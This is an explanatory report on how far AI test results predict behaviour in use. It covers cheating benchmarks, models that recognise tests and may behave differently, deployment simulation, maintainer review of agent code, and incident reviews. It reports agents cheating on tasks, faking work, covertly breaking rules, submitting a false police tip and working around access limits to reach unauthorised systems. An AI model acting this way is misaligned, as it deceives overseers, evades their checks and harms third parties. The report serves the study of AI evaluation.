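| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
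|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | Between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Each row compares a model with itself, so differences between models can't explain these gaps, though the scaffolds and settings may have differed. Differences between models could explain part of other gaps. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 46% of cases on CheatBench and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% on the tracker, and the newer version may cheat less.

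The choice of scenarios could account for most of the gap. GPT-6 Astra's rate on CheatBench was 0% in software repair and in a drawing competition, 55% in office work and 100% in tedious calculations. A different mix of these tasks could produce almost any average. Mathematical research accounts for over half of Claude Opus 5.5's 11.2% average, and the model's average over the other nine categories is 5.6%, close to the tracker's figure.

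The wording of the prompt also affects how often agents cheat. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the best chess programs. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder often reduced cheating but didn't end it, and one reminder made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more often.

The definitions could widen the gap further. An agent that opens a planted proof and then writes its own counts as cheating under CheatBench's definition, but it may not meet Gray Swan's because it still did the task. In software repair, CheatBench counts a task as cheated if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent with a 10% chance of cheating on each attempt would therefore have about a 27% chance of being counted after three attempts. Someone would have to apply both definitions to the same records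 to measure how much they contribute to the gap.

The order of the models is more consistent across the two measures than the rates are. Claude Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both, but which of those two is worse depends on the measure. Neither rate predicts how often an agent would cheat at an airline. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. Even an agent that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of other scenarios.

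### Why the agent did it

Run records show what an agent did, but they seldom show why. The agent's written reasoning may not explain its actions either, since it can conflict with what the agent does next. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's work, wrote that it shouldn't look at the work, and opened the file in its next action.

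Patterns across many records don't establish what caused a behavior either. Pitre and colleagues found that agents that agreed too early were more likely to ignore a tool's result later. Early agreement may cause agents to stop checking, or a hard question may cause both behaviors. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment.

Pitre and colleagues ran the same questions with and without access to evidence, so they could draw a firmer conclusion about its effect. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no clear difference.

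Some questions can't be answered from the record alone, which is the non-identifiability problem again. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that reads only the record can't tell apart two runs with identical records, even if only one kept to its goal. In the refund run from the first section, the record shows that the agent skipped the date check but not whether the refund was due.

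An airline can check its database to settle a question about a reservation, but not one about an agent's motives. If an agent refuses a refund that the policy forbids, the record may look the same whether the agent was following the policy or had noticed that the customer was simulated.

<!-- Editor's note: OpenAI's reasons for its February 2026 judgement on SWE-bench Verified are left out, because none of this section's pages covers them. If a page is found, a sentence on them belongs directly after that judgement. -->

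## Systems that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". An agent that notices its customer is simulated may still treat that customer like a real one, and the test result is then no less informative. But the result is not a reliable guide to real use if the agent's behaviour depends on a cue that appears only in tests, such as reservation numbers that look invented.

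A system can recognise a test without being conscious. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. Repeating the test would not have shown regulators what the cars emitted on the road.

The same applies to agents. Suppose agent A grants 1% of forbidden refund requests, in tests and in use alike. Agent B grants 1% when the reservation number looks invented and 20% when it looks real. If every test uses invented-looking numbers, the chance of 100 clean runs is:

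- for agent A, 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%
- for agent B, 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

Even a million runs with the same kind of number couldn't distinguish the two agents. In ten runs with realistic numbers, agent A would have a 90% chance of passing all ten and agent B only an 11% chance, so ten passes would raise the odds in favour of A about eightfold.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions still hold when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. A claim that the model can do something still holds, an estimate of how often it does so becomes less certain, and a claim that a harmful behaviour stays below some limit may be false. In the paper's example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If other evidence indicates that test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate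 in use is 25%.

Recognising a test can also inflate a system's capability score. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 managed to identify the web research benchmark BrowseComp and decrypt its answer key on only two of 1,266 problems, so the effect on the score was tiny.

### Measuring recognition

Testers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways.

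| Method | In the refund case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mentions | Search the agent's reasoning and messages for remarks that this may be a test | Misses recognition that the agent doesn't mention |
| Sorting | Show a model a test conversation and a real one, and ask which is the test | Shows what the model can tell when asked, not what it noticed while working |
| Changed belief | Make the agent more or less inclined to think it is in a test, and compare its refunds | The change may not work, or may affect more than the belief |

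In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat a model's unprompted mentions of being tested as a lower bound on recognition, and sorting tests from real use as closer to an upper bound.

A model that can tell tests from real conversations may only be reacting to how the tests look. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 37 open-weight models (models anyone can download) classified conversations as one or the other. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. Several models fell to chance level on prompts in which exam-style formatting was no longer correlated with testing. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell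 from 0.676 to 0.508. A model that reacts to format still undermines a test if that format never occurs in use, but testers can fix this by changing the format.

The simplest way to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested is to tell it that it is talking to real users, but this often fails. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time. If a model's behaviour doesn't change after the instruction, it may be because the model didn't believe it. Researchers therefore also edit a model's written reasoning or directly shift its internal activity.

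### A simulated research assistant

The UK AI Security Institute used the first two methods in an April 2026 case study (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The institute tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The institute used Petri, an open-source program in which another model plays the users and makes up the results of tool calls. Because Petri's tools and replies often looked fake, the institute added a scaffold that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

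A model may suspect a test because the environment looks unrealistic, for example when a tool returns an obviously invented reply. It may also suspect one because of the task, such as a request to make another model less inclined to protect itself. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues compared three sets of conversations:

| Conversations | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Institute staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
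| The same kind of work in the new scaffold | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios in the new scaffold | Sensitive | Simulated |

If models can tell the first set from the second, something in the environment reveals that it is a test. Mostly they couldn't do so when shown one conversation from each. The best model identified the test 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Models were much better at identifying the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise concludes, from tests of open-weight models, that recognition depends on how plausible the task is rather than on how realistic the scenario is.

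Suspicion caused by the task itself may do little harm to inferences from test results to real use. If a real user made the same odd request, the model would be suspicious then too, so the oddness wouldn't distinguish tests from real use. This assumes, though, that real cases look no more convincing than simulated ones. An actual research project comes with months of files and messages, which might persuade a model that the request is genuine.

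Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A grading model flagged a few cases, but the ones people reviewed were all false alarms. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the scenarios that the models most easily recognised as tests.

Without being asked, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before acting. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% with reasoning. GPT-5 never did, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. These rates also depend on how testers count. In Petri, the model running the test can go back and try another approach when the tested model mentions a possible test. Counting only the final version of each conversation gives a lower rate because it misses those earlier mentions.

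### Conflicting evidence on behaviour

Recognising a test matters for prediction only if it changes what a model does, and experiments disagree on whether it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' reasoning. The models took covert actions, meaning they secretly broke a rule, less often when the reasoning included thoughts about being tested and more often when those thoughts were missing. Training against scheming had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the measured improvement may have come from recognising tests.

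Knecht and colleagues (2026) also added and removed statements of awareness, but in open-weight reasoning models, and found at most small effects on the answers. Both results can be right, because the studies tested different models and different behaviour, and a model may have less to hide when answering a benchmark question than in a staged workplace. Also, if a model has already recognised a test from the prompt, deleting the sentence that mentions it from its reasoning may leave that recognition in place. Small effects from such edits are therefore weak evidence that recognition itself has small effects.

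Shifting a model's internal activity avoids this problem. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that this significantly changed safety behaviour, but the effect differed between models. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But those features may do more than help the model recognise tests, so suppressing them could have changed its behaviour in other ways.

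Nayan and colleagues instead added a sentence to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied:

| Added sentence | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Both sentences made the models more cautious, by similar amounts. Telling a model that it is being tested could therefore make it look safer than it is in ordinary use, where requests seldom include either sentence. Calling a situation hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models and raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Results from a test that the model recognises can overstate or understate harm, so testers need to measure which happens for their own model and task.

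### Recognition that models don't mention

The UK AI Security Institute later compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues give the figures:

| | Identified tests when asked | Mentioned a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less able to recognise tests.

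Signs of recognition also appear inside models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found them in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models and found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones moderately well. But a stronger signal barely predicted whether an answer would mention testing, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

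Researchers need to know which prompts a model took for tests to check whether an internal signal detects that recognition. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it takes a prompt for a test, though its written reasoning rarely mentions testing. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using three kinds of method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each kind had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. Picking the best of many versions inflates these scores, and Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

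The section sign appears mostly in answers to exam-like questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. In two tests of agents, it appeared in at most 0.2% of cases. The experiment therefore can't show how often agents recognise a staged scenario without mentioning it, and no other method measures that reliably yet.

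### Making tests look more like use

Testers can't reliably tell when a system has recognised a test, so they try to remove the cues that reveal it. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's simulated users and tools more realistic. Before each step, the model simulating them drafted several versions and revised them using criticism from a copy of the tested model. That copy then chose the most realistic version. The table shows how often the tested model judged the finished test more realistic than a real conversation. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50%.

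| Tested model | Petri alone | With revised steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

They also placed the tested models in real coding scaffolds. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below. Combining the two techniques worked better than either alone, though the tests remained easy to recognise.

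Making a test more realistic can also change what it measures. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no person to turn to. It behaved better in the revised tests, but largely because they no longer contained those situations. A change in score after a revision like this may therefore have nothing to do with whether the system recognises the test.

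*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from real coding sessions that users had made public. Lim and Neo cut a session partway through and let another model write the next user messages and tool results, steering towards a situation such as a locked file. Judges score only what the tested agent does after the cut. In comparisons with other real sessions, a judge model found the continued sessions more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for tests built from scratch. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used different judges and different real conversations.

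The agents also rarely voiced suspicion. A scan flagged 5 of 900 continued sessions as possible cases, compared with 1 of 100 original ones. But the realism comparison used only ten original sessions. Each continuation also lasted at most three exchanges, and longer ones might be easier to recognise as tests.

In Lim and Neo's tests, the rate of unwanted behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the scenario, so predicting the overall rate also requires testing the right mix of scenarios.

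### Deployment simulation

OpenAI gets both the realism and the mix from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without details that identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
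3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count how often each known kind occurs.
4. Use these rates as forecasts, and check them against real conversations after release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the software after the release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

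The method was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Those two figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts test. Across all kinds, the method was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

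For GPT-5.4, simply forecasting that the rates would not change did nearly as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average error was no lower. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate on eight of 11. Developers most need warning of such changes, but they don't know in advance which behaviours will change.

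The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation software. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

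Replayed conversations contain few test cues. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, the share was at least 98.9%. This comparison used GPT-5.2's own past conversations, so a new model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and databases that have since changed. For coding agents inside OpenAI, another model imitated the tools. It had access to the original session, the code from that time and examples of past tool replies. A judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the model lacked this extra information. An airline replaying last month's refund requests would likewise need its reservation records from that time.

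Deployment simulation works only for fairly common failures in familiar kinds of use. OpenAI puts the lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The forecasts also reflect what past users asked for, and people may ask a more capable model for different things. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but doing so raises the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

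### When a test stays informative

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to ask what a test can reveal about a model that plans its behaviour with the test in mind. In their example, a company gives a coding model 1,000 test tasks and then uses it for 10,000 real ones. The model is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always writes secure code, or misaligned, in which case its goal is to plant security flaws in real use. The company releases the model only if it finds no flaws in the tests. The table shows what finding no flaws implies under three assumptions about a misaligned model, with the updated beliefs from Bayes' rule in the third column.

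| Misaligned model | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned | Flaws in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws at a fixed 1% rate | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Plans, but can't tell tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Plans, and always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | Up to 10,000 |

In the second case, a model that plants more flaws achieves more if it passes, but is less likely to pass. In the simplest version of the game, the model does best by planting about one flaw per 1,000 tasks. The test therefore catches the misaligned model 63% of the time and limits the damage when the model passes. In the third case the test does neither, and the company learns nothing about the model's intentions.

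Real situations usually fall between the second and third cases, because only some tasks contain clues about whether they are tests. If these clues are common in tests but rare in use, a misaligned model may still misbehave in a test without one, so running more tests can catch it. If real use often contains clues that no test can reproduce, the model may have no reason to misbehave in any test, and a clean result is uninformative however many tests the company runs.

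All these results assume that the company notices every planted flaw. If a misaligned model can cause harm that looks like an honest mistake, even a perfectly realistic test will miss it. Kovařík and colleagues also warn against applying the numbers from these simple games to real systems. The games are more useful for showing which assumptions a safety argument depends on. For example, a company that relies on a clean test has to explain why real use won't contain clues that its tests lack. It can make that easier by restricting the model to the kinds of input its tests can reproduce.

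## Evidence from systems in use

An agent's performance in real work can confirm or contradict what tests predicted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes two reasons the two may differ. First, AI capabilities are uneven. A system that answers expert-level science questions may fail to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work, so a high score on hard tasks doesn't guarantee success on easier ones. Second, models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

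An older example of the gap comes from medicine. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of patients. It isn't a language model, but the example shows that a good field study needs a way to establish the right answer independently of the system. A hospital can find out which patients had sepsis whether or not the program warned of it, so researchers can count missed cases as well as false alarms. An airline can count both kinds of error in refunds only if it can establish the right decision without relying on the agent.

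Mondal and Bhardwaj collected more than two dozen such cases from education, healthcare, software and law. In some, the test measured a substitute for what people wanted, such as fluent legal writing instead of valid citations. In others, it measured immediate success but not lasting skill, or reported an average that hid failures for one group of people. The collection shows that the gap occurs in many fields, but not how often, because it consists of cases where something went wrong.

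Researchers and companies observe systems in use in four main ways:

| Design | At the airline | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Investigate each known mishap | A failure can happen, and often how | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
| Usage data | Count refunds and complaints across all conversations | How common visible outcomes are | Whether each outcome was right, and what people never asked the agent to do |
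| Expert review | Have experienced staff judge a sample of the agent's decisions | Whether the work meets the standard of the people who must accept it | Rare failures, and disagreements between experts |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which customers get the agent | What difference the agent makes | Rare harms, and effects on people who won't take part |

All four describe the models that people used at the time, which may no longer be the ones on sale.

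### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether an agent has fixed a bug. In a real open-source project, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide whether to merge a proposed change. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared the two standards in a study by Parker Whitfill and three colleagues (METR, 2026). They recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, which account for 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change.

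Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with acceptable changes for 34% of the tasks scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, scores from the automated tests averaged 24 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

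METR reports the average gap with and without the adjustment, which is enough to work out the underlying averages. The models passed the automated tests on about 58% of tasks, and the maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published margins leave out. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted acceptance rate would be about 41% and the gap about 16 points. If it were 81%, the gap would be about 30 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than METR's margins indicate, but the gap remains in both cases.

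Almost all of the tests' errors raised the scores. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the automated tests. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one task. The sample is small, but it suggests that the tests rarely reject valid changes.

The maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the bug at all. These differences matter for predicting improvement because a count of accepted changes can hide progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the automated tests now had only quality problems.

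METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but treats this as weak evidence. Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference falls to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

The review wasn't fully realistic either. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and they had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

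### Whether the agent saves time

An expert's judgement of a finished change doesn't show whether a developer gets more done with an agent, because even a rejected change takes time to read. Comparing tasks that developers did with and without AI would be misleading if they chose when to use it, since they would pick the tasks that suit it. A randomised trial decides at random which tasks are done with AI, so the two sets of tasks differ only by chance and by the use of AI.

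METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in 2025 and found that AI slowed them down. METR says the result surprised its own researchers and other experts, partly because leading models could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without help.

The maintainers' later verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising. Suppose a bug takes an hour to fix by hand, while instructing an agent and reading its attempt takes 15 minutes. If half the attempts are good enough, the average time is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, and the agent saves time. If only a fifth are, the average is 15 + 0.8 × 60 = 63 minutes, and the developer would have been faster alone. With these numbers, the agent saves time only if its success rate is above 25%. A developer who relied on the automated score could therefore be slowed down by an agent they expected to save them time.

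The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest because the agents have changed so much. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general dilemma in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A trial that takes months may end after most people have stopped using the tools it tested.

Selection can also affect a randomised trial. Developers who depend heavily on AI may refuse to join because they might have to work without it. The trial then measures the effect on the developers who do join, who may gain less from AI. In customer service, some people may hang up when they reach an agent. If the airline leaves them out of its analysis, the remaining customers in the two groups are no longer comparable.

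Randomisation doesn't help much with rare harms, and a trial can miss a once-in-a-thousand overpayment just as a test can.

### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* extends expert review to many other kinds of work. On the platform Upwork, 358 freelancers supplied completed projects, each with the client's brief, the input files, the finished work, and the time and price. The designers narrowed 550 projects to 240, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent succeeds if human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

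The success rate started very low but has risen quickly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index*. The July 2026 figure below comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the latest figure comes from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

| Time | Best result | Projects completed to a professional standard |
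|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| About a year after the first result | Top models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Around a fifth |

Chance can't explain this rise. The first score corresponds to 6 of 240 projects and the July score to 35 of 218. Reviewers couldn't assess the other 22 projects because the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 during the test. Even if the model had failed all 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

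Some of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the July tests used a new scaffold, in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The higher score is still useful to companies, since they can buy the same combination of model, scaffold and budget. But the comparison can't show how much better the model itself had become.

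Human review is slow and expensive, so the organisers tried using AI judges instead. The judges ranked the new models correctly but rated them far too generously, and GPT-5.5's score was almost three times too high. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was faulty. A judge had to open the 3D file in the right software to notice the fault, and agents are still poor at operating such software. Someone who used AI judges to choose between AI models might have chosen well but greatly overestimated how much work the chosen model could do.

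The success rate of a fifth applies to the kinds of projects tested, not to all freelance work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the designers left out work that required physical labour or direct contact with the client. These exclusions make the test easier to repeat, but contact with clients is a common part of the job. A freelancer who doesn't understand a brief can ask about it. An agent that could ask might avoid some of its failures, but it would also have to handle clients who change their minds.

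Results also depend heavily on whether reviewers give partial credit. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including the successors to those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results are compatible because a report can meet most of the criteria and still be unfit to publish.

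### What people give the agent to do

Researchers still chose the projects and bugs in these studies, whereas usage data show what people do with AI day to day. For example, Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By their estimates, a single contributor's merged work would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of days.

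This is evidence that people who work with AI can produce a great deal of accepted code, but it doesn't give the agents' success rate. The data exclude changes that the project rejected and attempts that a developer abandoned before submitting anything. The time estimates come from AI models, which could be wrong in the same direction. The people who work on a programming agent are also probably unusually good at using one.

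Even a complete record of successes and failures would depend on which tasks people chose to delegate. Suppose the airline's agent handles 95% of simple refunds correctly and 50% of difficult ones. If 10% of the cases staff give it are difficult, it succeeds 90.5% of the time. If the airline then sends it every request, and 40% of them are difficult, its success rate falls to 77% even though the agent hasn't changed. The earlier figure was correct for the cases the agent received.

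Researchers can also use logs of real requests to measure how much test inputs differ from them. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur converted each text into a list of numbers in two ways. One method counted words and gave more weight to rare ones, and the other used a neural network that assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The table gives the average similarity between texts, where identical texts would score 1.

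| Texts compared | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts with other test prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Test prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, which is direct evidence of distribution shift. Kaur calculates that detecting rare harms takes larger samples, but these wouldn't remove the shift if the extra prompts were of the same kind.

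However, the ratio alone overstates the difference. Prompts in any narrow collection resemble each other more than they resemble those in a varied one, so it would help to know how similar the real queries are to each other. If that figure is also about 0.055, the low similarity between test prompts and real queries may mostly reflect the variety of real use. Kaur also found that test prompts and real queries were separate on two measures that compare whole collections. But AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other on those measures as from ordinary use, so the choice of test set also matters.

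The real queries come from ordinary use, so we should expect requests designed to provoke harm to look different. These requests might closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur makes no claim about this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

Text similarity also leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. A customer may write "I booked this flight ten hours ago" whether or not it's true, but the correct response under the refund policy depends on whether it is. The comparison also excludes tools, files and reservation records, which are part of an agent's input. Differences in wording, meanwhile, can be harmless. If an agent handles formal and informal requests equally well, a test with only formal requests may predict its behaviour accurately despite a low similarity score.

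An airline could therefore use text similarity to find kinds of requests missing from its tests, but it would still have to run the agent on those requests to learn whether it fails. ShellBench uses tasks built from logged requests, and OpenAI's deployment simulation replays past conversations, so both start closer to the real mix of requests.

### A false tip to the police

Live observation can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In October 2026 Anthropic published an internal review of unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive,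 but didn't forbid submitting forms.

On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the public tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had marked the tip as spam, so investigators didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

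A scripted test could easily have missed this failure. The instructions list the dangers that someone had foreseen, and a test based on that list would have checked for purchases and log-ins. Even in live use, the failure was found only because someone searched the records. A reporting system that relied on complaints from the people affected would have recorded nothing.

AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists four kinds of incident in Anthropic's review: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms, getting around fees or access tokens, and using short web addresses to evade other limits. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the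 final step of a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. Anthropic interprets the police tip as example content rather than an attempt to deceive, though it says this view may change with further analysis. The incident shows that the model can submit a false tip under those instructions, but its motive remains uncertain.

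The incidents also can't show how often customers' agents do such things. They occurred in Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, and few customers ask a model to invent tasks on random web pages. Estimating a rate would require the number of comparable runs and the number of incidents, including those nobody found.

An earlier investigation shows how hard it is to find every incident. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The first review of the records found three incidents but missed a fourth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that Anthropic came across the missing records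 while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently.

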